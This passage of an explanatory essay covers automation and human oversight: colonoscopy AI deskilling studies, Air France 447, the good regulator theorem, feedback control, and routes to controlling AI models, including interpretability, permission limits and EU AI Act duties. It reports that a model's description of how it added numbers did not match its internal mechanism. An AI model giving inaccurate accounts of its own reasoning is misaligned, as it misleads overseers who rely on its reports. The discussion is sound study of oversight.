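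Other changes during the study could also explain the fall. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The later patients were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues still found a fall after adjusting for age and sex, but 37% of the patients had no recorded reason for the examination. The falls were also largest at the two centres with the highest starting rates, as would happen if those rates had been unusually high that autumn by chance. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation as another possible explanation.

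Two other figures make the result harder to interpret. After the AI arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations that used it, compared with 28.4% of examinations before it arrived. The patients may have changed, or the doctors may have been looking less carefully even with help. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, at about 0.06 per examination in both periods.

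A later Norwegian trial followed doctors for longer. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) had 13 endoscopists work without AI, then with it, then without it again, over 5,013 examinations. The researchers counted examinations that found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
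|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change from the first period to the last in either group. The less experienced doctors had gained more than a year's practice by then, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and some of them did very few examinations in the last period. This is less of a concern for the experienced group, who are also more comparable to the Polish doctors.

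The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were using AI on other days of the same weeks, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm could be temporary. The Polish figures also support this, since nearly half the examinations after the AI arrived were done without it, and doctors who get that much practice are unlikely to have forgotten how to look. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when it is off, which would mean the doctors still had the skill.

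Other evidence is more reassuring but no more decisive. Okumura and colleagues found that doctors' unaided detection rates did not fall over the three years after AI was introduced. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this a reassuring signal, but doctors may improve over three years for other reasons. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that trainees who learned with AI did better in later examinations, but the study compared only six endoscopists.

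### Air France 447

Unlike these doctors, the crew of Air France flight 447 had to take over in an emergency. Their Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the night of 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. This account follows the 2012 final report of the BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau.

About three and a half hours into the flight, the captain went to rest and left two co-pilots in charge. The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet on autopilot. At 2:10:05, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the readings became inconsistent. The autopilot and automatic thrust switched off. The flight controls also changed from "normal law" to "alternate law", a mode with fewer protections against dangerous manoeuvres.

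The co-pilot in the right-hand seat said, "I have the controls." The aircraft was rolling to the right, and he corrected the roll with large stick movements, but he also pulled the nose up. The speed shown on the left-hand display had dropped from about 275 knots to 60. The other co-pilot said they had lost the speeds and read out the change of control law. He then noticed they were climbing and told his colleague several times to descend. His colleague lowered the nose a little, but the aircraft kept climbing and losing speed.

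The left-hand speed display was wrong for only 29 seconds. By about a minute after the autopilot switched off, all three speed displays were working and agreed on 185 knots, and the stall warning was sounding continuously. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. The pilot has to lower the nose to recover, but the co-pilot had applied full thrust and was still pulling the nose up.

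The captain came back about a minute and a half after the trouble began, when the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. All the recorded speeds became invalid again, and the stall warning stopped after 54 seconds, although the aircraft was still stalled. When the co-pilot lowered the nose shortly afterwards, the speeds became valid and the warning started again. A pilot who didn't know why could easily have thought lowering the nose was the mistake. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot switched off, and everyone on board died.

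The BEA concluded that the crew did not connect the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for that failure, and never diagnosed the stall. Bangalore Aviation quotes the report as finding that they "likely never understood" that they had lost only their airspeed information. They failed to understand what was happening, but it is less clear that they had lost an earlier understanding. The report's summary of what led to the crash doesn't mention flying skills fading through years of automated flight.

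The pilots may never have learned some of what they needed. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* lists among the causes a lack of training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. The captain had practised an unreliable-speed exercise in a simulator in 1997 and again in the 2008–2009 training season, but he was out of the cockpit when the readings failed.

The investigators didn't blame only the crew either. Their 41 safety recommendations covered cockpit design, certification and the authorities that oversee airlines, as well as training. Airbus and Air France already knew that the probes could ice up, and according to AVweb, European regulators had decided not to make airlines replace them. The investigators had trouble explaining why the crew ignored the stall alarm. Hürriyet Daily News' *Human, technical errors caused Rio-Paris crash* reports that they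 thought the reason might be that the crew didn't understand the sound, or that it was too discreet.

### Why automate anyway

Flying has become far safer over the decades in which airlines automated their cockpits. Engines, weather radar and training also improved over those decades, but automation almost certainly accounts for some of the gain, so this crash doesn't show that pilots should fly everything by hand.

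The benefit is easier to measure in medicine. Budzyń and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. The gain in everyday use may be smaller. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* reports rates of 29.5% with AI and 27.3% without across 17,604 examinations, with no difference for advanced adenomas. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* notes that it is still unclear whether finding more small growths prevents deaths.

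Suppose, though, that the gain is real and that the Polish fall is too. AI then helps patients overall if the doctors use it often enough:

share of examinations that must use AI = loss without AI / (gain with AI + loss without AI)

With a gain of 8.1 points and a loss of 6, the share is 6 / 14.1, or about 43%. But Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the trials overstated the gain, because the doctors in them may have been doing worse than usual on the examinations without AI. If all 6 points of the fall are hidden in the 8.1, the true gain is only 2.1 points, and doctors would have to use AI in 74% of examinations. A hospital where the system is nearly always on would come out ahead either way. (These figures come from different groups of patients, so the sum shows only how the answer depends on them.)

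So a supervisor needs the skills they'll use when the machine stops, not every skill it replaced. If the AI fails, an endoscopist has to search as carefully as before, but can postpone the examination if necessary. A pilot has to keep flying, so he needs to know which instruments he can still trust, what nose angle and thrust will keep the aircraft level, and which protections have gone. He doesn't need to know how the software detects a blocked probe. The buyer needs to know how to switch his boiler to manual and how much heat the house loses.

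### Keeping a supervisor ready

The simplest remedy is to give the person less to do. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is easy and cheap, as it is for a boiler. Where a failure develops within seconds, she thought a reliable automatic response was necessary. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the plant. That leaves the cases where a person has a few minutes to think, or can gain time with a thoroughly practised response.

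For manual skills, she suggested letting operators control the process themselves for a short time in every shift. Casner and colleagues also want pilots to practise more, but to choose carefully what they practise. Pilots who switch off the autopilot usually still follow a display that shows them how to move the controls, which probably doesn't keep them good at reading the basic instruments. They also need to practise the mental work, because it suffered most. The buyer could do something similar one evening a month by working out the heating's start time himself before looking at the program's answer, which would also test the program.

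Practice on the real system can't cover dangerous faults, so supervisors need simulators for those. A crude simulator is enough to teach how a process behaves, but teaching fast reactions requires a realistic one. Trainers can't simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge wanted them to teach general problem-solving. She found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence. The pilots' results give her some support. Those who said they at least sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training did no better in the experiment than the others. Casner and colleagues suspect that these pilots had practised only a few familiar failures.

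A good display can reveal faults that automatic control hides. The buyer's thermostat read 20 °C while his insulation got wetter, but a meter on the boiler would have shown its output rising year by year. The meter should also sound an alert, for instance if the boiler needs more than 3.5 kW on a 0 °C night, because he won't watch a reading that is nearly always normal. Displays can't replace knowledge, though. The Air France cockpit showed that the protections had gone, and the co-pilot read the message aloud, but FlightGlobal reports that the pilots may not have understood what it meant. Bainbridge also wondered whether people learn less about a process when the display is so clear that they hardly have to think about the process.

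A system that fails slowly gives its supervisor time to do that thinking. If the buyer's boiler stops when it is 0 °C outside, the house cools from 20 °C to 10 °C in:

(2 kWh per degree / 0.15 kW per degree) × ln 2 ≈ 9.2 hours

Before the insulation, the same fall would have taken about 6.9 hours. The Air France crew had 46 seconds between the autopilot switching off and the start of the continuous stall warning.

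Slow failure can be dangerous if nobody notices it, though. Engineers sometimes praise "graceful degradation", in which a system gets gradually worse instead of stopping. Bainbridge thought this was a bad aim for automatic systems because it makes failures hard to spot. She wanted them to "fail obviously". A system can do both if it raises the alarm immediately, well before any damage is done. The buyer's program should send an alert as soon as the boiler stops, while the house is still warm.

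None of these studies compared the remedies, and any of the remedies can backfire. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) applies Bainbridge's idea of irony to training, procedures and design as well as automation. Extra alarms, for instance, can confuse the people they are meant to help. For the buyer, an alert and a well-insulated house would probably help more than any amount of practice. An airline can't slow down a stall, so it has to spend more on simulators and on flying by hand.

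Operators who take over once in ten years have to learn nearly all of the process in training, because they don't handle the daily alarms that would teach it to them on the job. Bainbridge's last irony was that operators of the most reliable systems may therefore need the most training, though their managers will see the least reason to pay for it when nothing goes wrong.

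## Whether controlling a technology requires understanding it

Airlines can train pilots because engineers know how the aircraft works. The companies that train AI models can't explain in detail how a model reaches most of its answers, and many people doubt that anyone can control a technology that nobody understands.

The doubt that people can control a technology without understanding it rests on an argument that would apply to any machine. Controlling a system means keeping its results within limits that people have chosen, and correcting or stopping it when the results go outside them. Someone therefore has to notice when it is going wrong and know which action will help. Both require a model of the system, so no one can control it unless someone has that model.

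### Noticing and correcting

The neighbour doesn't know how his house loses heat, but he notices when he is cold, because he has a standard to compare the result with. He would be slower to notice mould behind the bathroom cabinet, because he wouldn't think to look there unless he knew that sealing draughts keeps damp air in. So people need very little knowledge to notice a failure that affects the result they care about, but they need more to notice one that appears somewhere else or years later.

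Correcting a system can take even less knowledge, because most machines have an off switch. The neighbour only has to know whether it is safe to turn the boiler off. But on a −10 °C night his pipes may freeze if he leaves it off for long, and a pilot can't switch off an aircraft in flight. When stopping is dangerous, somebody has to find a better action, and they can do so by trial and error only if the failed attempts do little harm.

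These examples suggest that people need to know something about a system to control it, but not necessarily how it works. A well-known theorem appears to prove that they need to know more.

### The good regulator theorem

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to show that controlling a system well requires making a model of it. They used "regulator" to mean whatever does the controlling, such as an airport's control tower or the brain of a hunter aiming at a pheasant.

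Suppose, to take a smaller case, that a boiler has three settings and every night is either mild or cold. The room settles at these temperatures:

| | Off | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild night | 15 °C | 20 °C | 25 °C |
| Cold night | 10 °C | 15 °C | 20 °C |

Conant and Ashby counted a regulator as successful if it made the outcome as predictable as possible. They measured this by entropy, which is 0 when the outcome is always the same:

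H = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

Here *p(z)* is the probability of the outcome *z*. If mild and cold nights are equally common, a boiler left on low gives 20 °C half the time and 15 °C the other half, so the entropy is 1 bit. A regulator that chooses low on mild nights and high on cold ones gives 20 °C every time, so the entropy is 0.

The proof starts by supposing that the best regulator sometimes uses two different settings on the same kind of night, and that they lead to different temperatures. Always choosing the setting that leads to the more common temperature would make the outcome more predictable, so this regulator can't be the best. All the settings the best regulator uses on one kind of night must therefore lead to the same temperature, and it can do just as well by using only one of them. It then follows a fixed list with one setting for each kind of night, and Conant and Ashby called such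 a regulator a model of the system.

The proof assumes that the regulator's choice depends directly on the state of the system, here the kind of night. It also assumes that the state and the setting together determine the outcome, and that the probabilities of the states stay roughly constant. "Good" is also narrow, because the entropy measure depends only on how consistent the outcome is. A boiler that is off on mild nights and low on cold ones, keeping the room at 15 °C every night, is by this measure as good as one that keeps it at 20 °C.

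Conant and Ashby acknowledged that a regulator can be just as successful without being a model of the system it regulates, though they called such regulators "unnecessarily complex". For example, a regulator might toss a coin to choose between two settings that have the same effect. Their theorem therefore covers only the simplest of the best regulators, although they used the word "every" in the title. The paper has more than 1,700 citations, according to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, but readers still dispute what it shows.

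Wentworth argued in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that the original theorem's claim is false if making a model means working out a system's variables and structure from evidence. A regulator that only copied its input would count as a model, however complex the system. The proof also assumes the regulator knows the system's state perfectly, so it has nothing to work out.

The objection is right. A card beside the boiler that lists a low setting for mild weather and a high setting for cold weather is a model in the theorem's sense. The neighbour's dial marks are also a model if he has one for each kind of weather, yet he can't say how insulation would change them. The theorem can't show that control requires working understanding, because his black-box rule already satisfies it.

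### When a regulator does need a model

Wentworth then identified four conditions under which the best regulator must store a model. The regulator has to make the best possible decisions. It receives some information early and has to store what it will need later. It stores as little as it can. The later information can present it with many different problems, enough that any difference in the probabilities it assigns to the system's states would change the best decision in at least one of them. Under those conditions, what it stores must be equivalent to the probabilities of all the system's possible states, given the early information.

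The two owners show why the last condition is important. The neighbour only has to decide where to set the dial tonight, so his marks are all he needs to keep. The woman takes her readings in October without knowing whether she will have to choose a boiler, judge an installer's advice or find an open window. She can't store an answer to each of these, so she keeps the heat loss per degree and works out each one when she needs it.

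The proof covers only the best possible regulators, and people usually settle for much less. But it gives a reason to expect understanding to matter most to people who must handle problems nobody listed in advance.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved a version that does cover every good regulator. To count as good, a regulator only has to keep the system within an acceptable range, such as 19 to 25 °C, when the system starts from suitable conditions. An observer can then interpret the regulator's internal states as beliefs about its surroundings that update consistently with new information. But these beliefs may be trivial, and they are partly the observer's choice, since another observer might attribute different ones to the same device.

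The claim that control always needs a model can be true under a very loose definition of "model", but not if a model has to be something that would help an owner repair or alter the system.

### What a thermostat can do without a model

An ordinary thermostat contains nothing that corresponds to the walls, the weather or the boiler's power. If someone opens a window, the room cools and the boiler runs for longer, even though the thermostat cannot detect the open window.

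Conant and Ashby called this kind of feedback control "primitive and demonstrably inferior", because it acts only after the temperature has fallen. A cow does better because nerves in its skin respond to cold air by triggering extra heat before its blood has cooled. But feedback is far more useful than their description suggests. In *Feedback Fundamentals*, Åström (2020) lists among its benefits that it reduces the effect of disturbances and makes good systems from bad components. Åström also warns that it can make a system unstable and that it feeds measurement errors into the system.

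Setting up the heating still required some understanding. The installer had to connect the thermostat the right way round, because with the wires reversed it would heat a warm room and leave a cold one unheated. Somebody also had to choose a boiler with enough power. But neither task required knowing the exact heat loss, and the householder didn't need to know any of this.

Delay makes it harder to control something using feedback. Suppose the thermometer always shows the temperature from an hour ago, and every hour somebody makes a correction big enough to close the gap it shows. The room has been at 16 °C for some time, and they want 20 °C. Over the next seven hours the room goes to 20, 24, 24, 20, 16, 16 and 20 °C, and it keeps swinging for ever. If they correct only half the gap each time, the first six temperatures are 18, 20, 21, 21, 20.5 and 20 °C, and the swings die away. To choose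 the gentler correction in advance, they have to know about the delay, but they don't have to know why the thermometer is slow.

Speed sets another limit. Stein (2003), a control engineer, explained in *Respect the Unstable* why people can balance a long stick on a hand but not a short one. An upright stick falls faster the shorter it is. If its weight is all at the top, a small lean grows at the rate *p* = √(*g*/*L*), where *g* is the acceleration of gravity and *L* the length. A person can correct movements up to a frequency of about 2 Hz, or Ω = 12.6 radians a second. Even with the best possible corrections, the loop of eye, hand and stick then magnifies small errors by at least:

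magnification = e^(πp/Ω)

| Length of stick | Time for a small lean to double | Least magnification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.22 s | 2.2 |
| 45 cm | 0.15 s | 3.2 |
| 10 cm | 0.07 s | 12 |

At a magnification of 12, a tiny imperfection in the person's movements is enough to make the stick fall. A physicist who could derive these numbers would drop it just as quickly. Understanding a system therefore doesn't guarantee control of it, because the controller must also be fast enough. Engineers use faster machines to fly aircraft that no pilot could keep steady by hand. Stein warned that the automatic controls then become critical, because the pilot can't fall back on manual control.

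Feedback suits systems in which people can see errors quickly, correct them faster than they grow, and undo the damage. Heating a room usually meets all three conditions, while a new medicine that damages the liver after ten years meets none.

### People who can steer but not explain

People can also learn to control a system without being able to describe it. Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, found that practice made people better at controlling simple computer simulations but no better at answering questions about them. One simulation was a sugar factory, where a person tried to keep production at 9,000 tons by choosing how many workers to employ. If *P* is production in thousands of tons and *W* is the number of workers in hundreds, the rule was:

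P this time = 2 × W − P last time

In the same work, the people who controlled the factory best tended to answer the questions worst. Some psychologists took this as a sign of two separate ways of learning, one of them unconscious. *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge* (Buchner, Funke and Berry, 1995) proposes a simpler explanation. Somebody who gets production to 9,000 tons and employs 900 workers will keep getting about 9,000 tons, because 2 × 9 − 9 = 9, apart from small random changes, so they see the same situation again and again. Somebody who keeps missing the target sees more of what the factory can do, which helps with the questions because they covered the whole range.

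Their experiments supported this, but only under certain conditions. The students they tested weren't very skilled. In the first experiment, the 38 students were on target in about eight of their first 30 attempts and nine of the next 30, and answered about five of 12 questions correctly.

The good controllers had learned only the small part of the system they needed. That knowledge would be much less useful if the target changed to 3,000 tons. Someone who knew the rule would employ 600 workers once, since 2 × 6 − 9 = 3, and 300 after that, but someone who knew only that 900 workers keep production steady at 9,000 tons would have to start experimenting again.

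The sugar factory shows the result of each decision at once. *Boom, bust, and failures to learn in experimental markets* (Paich and Sterman, 1992) tested 122 students, mostly from a business school, on a simulation with longer delays. Each student ran a company selling a new product for ten simulated years, setting the product's price and a target for factory capacity every quarter. New capacity took about a year to arrive. Buyers told their friends about the product, so sales grew faster and faster until nearly everyone who wanted one had one, and then sales collapsed.

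One student kept ordering capacity while sales were rising. Orders peaked in the twelfth quarter at about 2.7 million units, but his capacity kept growing, reaching 3.7 million by the eighteenth, when orders were at their lowest. He wrote "Fire the CEO" in his log as his losses reached $475 million.

Paich and Sterman compared the students with a simple rule that set prices 25% above cost and ordered enough capacity for half the market, on the assumption that sales would keep growing at their current rate. Even without allowing for the coming collapse in sales, the rule made more money than the students in 492 of 565 trials, and the students averaged less than 24% of its profit. Over five attempts, they improved from 13% of the rule's profit to 63%. But they improved no more in the markets with strong feedback than in the easier ones, which suggests that they had learned what sales figures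 to expect without learning how the market worked.

This result supports neither side completely. The students did badly because they misunderstood the delays, yet a rule that contained no theory of the market's collapse beat them. But the researchers who wrote the rule understood the market and had decided how strongly the rule should respond to growth and to unfilled orders. An owner can often rely on a simple controller because somebody else understood the system well enough to choose a suitable one.

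### Systems that fail in unexpected combinations

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow described systems that neither feedback nor expert knowledge is enough to control. He classified technologies by two properties. A system has complex interactions if its parts can affect one another in ways that its designers didn't plan and its operators can't see. It is tightly coupled if one event quickly leads to the next, leaving no time to stop and think. A university has complex interactions, but its parts are loosely coupled, so people have time to sort out a problem in one department. A dam is tightly coupled, but its parts affect one another in simple ways. Perrow thought that systems with both properties, such as nuclear power plants, would sometimes have serious accidents however carefully people ran them.

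His main example was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators thought this meant it had closed. Other instruments suggested there was too much water in the system, so the operators reduced the emergency supply. More than two hours passed before somebody shut off the leak, and part of the reactor core melted.

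Nuclear engineers understood valves, pumps and reactors well, but the operators lacked a correct picture of what this plant was doing that morning. The accident therefore supports the claim that control requires a model, but the model must be up to date, and whoever is on duty must have it in mind.

Perrow also thought such systems place contradictory demands on their operators, who need freedom to investigate and improvise because the interactions are complex, but must also carry out drilled procedures immediately because the coupling is tight. Critics replied that some organisations, such as the crews of aircraft carriers, run dangerous and complicated systems with very few accidents. Perrow's theory doesn't predict how often accidents should happen, so it is hard to settle the dispute by counting them. His two properties are still useful as a warning. An owner who can't simplify a system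 may be able to loosen its coupling, for instance with a large water tank or a well-insulated house, to allow time to find out what is wrong.

### Answers without explanations

The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain argued in *Intellectual Debt* (2019) that people take on a debt when they find an answer that works and put off explaining it. They may be tempted to do this because they can control many things they don't understand. Doctors have often done it, as when they prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone could explain its effects. The debt does no harm while the answer keeps working, but without an explanation, people can't predict when it will fail.

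Zittrain worried most about how many unexplained answers would interact. He described two booksellers on Amazon whose software set the price of a textbook about flies. One program priced its copy slightly below the second's, and the second set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. Each rule was sensible on its own, but together they raised the price by about 27% each round, until the book cost millions of dollars. Machine learning produces answers much faster than anyone can explain them, so he expected such interactions to become more common and harder to trace.

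The philosopher Alex John London took the other side in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). He argued that demanding an explanation before using an AI system holds it to a standard that medicine doesn't meet. Doctors have long used lithium to steady patients' moods, although researchers are unsure how it works. Evidence from patients justifies using it. Medical explanations of how treatments work are also often incomplete or wrong, so having one can give people false confidence.

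In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, begun in the 1980s, two drugs suppressed extra heartbeats in heart attack survivors as expected, but more of the patients who took them died than of those who took a placebo. Doctors had expected the drugs to save lives because they knew that patients with extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die.

London wanted people to test even an accurate program for the particular task it will do, and to restrict it to that task. A case that Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015 shows how hard this can be. A program that had learned from hospital records rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was true in the records because doctors had been sending patients with asthma straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the program to decide whom to send home could have killed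 some of those patients.

Testing the program against the same records would have made its mistake look correct. Researchers noticed the mistake because they could read the rules that a simpler program had learned, and doctors knew how asthma affects the lungs. London could answer, correctly, that the records were the wrong test because they didn't show what would happen if the hospital acted on the predictions. But somebody had to understand how the hospital treated asthma to see this.

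London's case is strong when people can run a fair trial and later conditions stay close to those of the trial. Zittrain's is stronger when the system will be used in new conditions or will interact with systems that nobody tested alongside it.

### Four routes to control

People have at least four ways to keep a system under control, and each requires somebody to understand something different.

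| Route | What somebody has to understand | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the mechanism | How the parts affect one another | The system is too complicated, or has changed |
| Testing behaviour | What a good result is, and what conditions the system will meet | It meets conditions nobody tested |
| Limiting what it may do | What it can reach, and how much harm each action could cause | The limits break, or people relax them |
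| Relying on experts and institutions | Who is competent, and what they stand to gain | The experts don't know either, or nobody acts on their advice |

Showing that failures are rare takes many tests. If a system fails with probability *f* on each use, the chance that it passes *n* tests in a row is (1 − *f*)^*n*. To be 95% sure that the failure rate is below *f*, a tester needs about 3/*f* tests without a failure. That is about 300 tests for a rate of 1 in 100, and 300,000 for a rate of 1 in 100,000. The tests must also resemble the conditions of use. Knowing the mechanism can reduce the number of tests needed, as when the homeowner used one reading at 0 °C to work out what would happen at −10 °C.

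Limits work even when no one knows how often a system fails. Suppose the homeowner has never read her 200 lines of code. Her boiler can't deliver more than 5 kW, so no program can make it produce more than 120 kWh of heat in a day. A separate cut-out stops the boiler if the water gets too hot, whatever the program does. She still has to understand the boiler and the cut-out, but that is much easier than finding every mistake in the code. These limits cap her bill and prevent overheating, but they can't keep her house warm, and very tight limits may stop a system from being useful.

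People who rely on experts leave the understanding to them. Hardwig argued for trusting experts on the assumption that they have good reasons for their beliefs. If no expert knows how a technology works, the public can still trust experts, but only about the behaviour they have tested or the limits they have built.

The routes to control work best together because they tend to fail for different reasons. A careful owner of a complicated system tests it, limits what it can do, gets an outside opinion, and learns as much about how it works as she can use.

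### What researchers can explain about AI models

AI models are hard to control by the first route, because people train them instead of designing each part. Engineers choose the data, the scoring and the overall structure, and a computer then adjusts billions of numbers to improve the scores. Like Thompson's evolved circuit, the resulting model can work well even though no one planned its parts.

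Interpretability researchers try to work out afterwards what the numbers do. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay by a company that sells such research, describes training as "guess-and-check". Engineers train a model, test it, change the training in a way they hope will help, and train again. The essay compares this to an open-loop control system, one that acts without watching the result as it goes. (The tests between rounds do provide feedback, but it comes late.)

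Goodfire gives the example of a model trained on arithmetic written in the style of a pirate. The model gets better at arithmetic, but it also learns to talk like a pirate. By breaking the change in the model into labelled parts, researchers can see both effects, along with others nobody intended, such as more use of encouraging language. Goodfire wants to choose among these effects during training, so that the model learns the arithmetic but not the pirate style. It reports that simply blocking the unwanted part fails, because the model learns the same behaviour in another way, and that some other methods avoid this.

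The essay acknowledges limits to the company's techniques. They can shape "relatively simple behaviors", but researchers are only beginning to understand how parts of a model work together in circuits, and have done little work on models that carry out long series of actions. The meaning of a part can also change as training continues, so an earlier label may no longer be correct. These admissions are more credible than the essay's optimism, since the company profits if people believe that interpretability will solve the problem.

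Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) shows how detailed the successes can be. Researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's models, added 36 and 59. One group of internal features estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit exactly, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the standard method of carrying the 1. A model's own explanation can therefore be a poor guide to how it works, as Bill's account of his thermostat was.

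The researchers also reported that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, it captured only part of what the model was doing. This is real knowledge of the model's mechanisms, but it isn't enough to predict everything the model will do in a new situation.

For now, controlling an AI model depends mostly on the other three routes. Testers can measure its behaviour, but people will make far more kinds of request than anyone can test. Limits look more promising in one respect, because the software that restricts a model is ordinary software, which engineers design piece by piece and can understand. If an agent has permission to read the homeowner's files but not to change them, and that restriction works, nobody needs to understand the model to know that it can't change them. But people give agents more permissions to make them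 more useful, and each permission adds to what the tests have to cover.

Interpretability could still help with this. If researchers found that a model had learned the wrong lesson about asthma, testers would know which cases to check. Goodfire warns that a measurement used to train a model is no longer an independent check on it. The company suggests training with one set of techniques and testing with another, which seems sensible but needs evidence that the two sets don't miss the same problems.

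### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act turns some of these ideas into legal duties. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that help employers choose staff or banks decide who gets credit. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate in each case, the overseers must be able to:

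- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- stay aware that people tend to rely too much on automatic recommendations
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- intervene, or stop it safely

Article 14 doesn't require overseers to know the mechanism. A bank clerk could comply without knowing how the program combines income and age, provided she knows which kinds of applicant it assesses poorly and can overrule it. In terms of the four routes, the law mainly requires knowledge of behaviour and the power to impose a limit, which is more realistic than requiring full understanding. But somebody has to find the system's limitations before the clerk can know them, so she depends on how well the provider tested it.

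These duties are not yet in force. They were due to start in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI built into certain regulated products. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment has moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

### Can people do what the rules ask?

Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, doubts that duties like these will work. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he compared 41 policies that require or recommend human oversight of these algorithms with research on how people use automated advice. He found that people often can't do what the policies expect. They follow bad recommendations, override good ones, and have trouble judging how accurate a system is. Explanations of the system's reasoning don't reliably help, and can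 make people trust it more even when it is wrong.

Bainbridge had noticed a similar problem among factory operators. Green also described a political danger, in which an agency uses the person in the loop to justify adopting a faulty system and then blames that person when the system fails.

An overseer can even increase the number of mistakes. Suppose a program decides 2% of cases wrongly. The overseer catches 30% of these mistakes, which leaves 1.4% of cases wrong, but she also overturns 1% of the correct decisions, which adds another 0.98%. The total is 2.38%, so the agency would have made fewer mistakes without her. To reduce mistakes while catching only 30% of them, she would have to overturn fewer than about 0.6% of the correct decisions, and the agency can't know whether she does unless it measures her work.

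The agency can do this by planting faults, as a friend did to test the homeowner. If it mixes known mistakes in with the real cases, it can count how many the overseer catches and how many correct decisions she overturns. It has to remove the planted cases before they affect anyone. It should also test her late in the day and after months in the job. Balepur and colleagues argue that programmers who don't understand their code are less able to oversee the agent that wrote it. They measured understanding and not oversight, but their students' ability to reject the agent's changes did not give them the knowledge to use it well.

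Green's remedy is to make institutions responsible. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that using one is appropriate at all and give evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed. The public and its representatives could then review the agency's case and reject it. This would require understanding from an organisation that has time to run tests, instead of from a clerk who has two minutes per decision.

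A weakness of the proposal is that an agency that wants the system will be judging the evidence for it. Outside reviewers reduce this problem if they can see the test results and reject the system. Not all of them need to know how the program works, but at least one must know the job it's meant to do well enough to spot another case like the asthma one.
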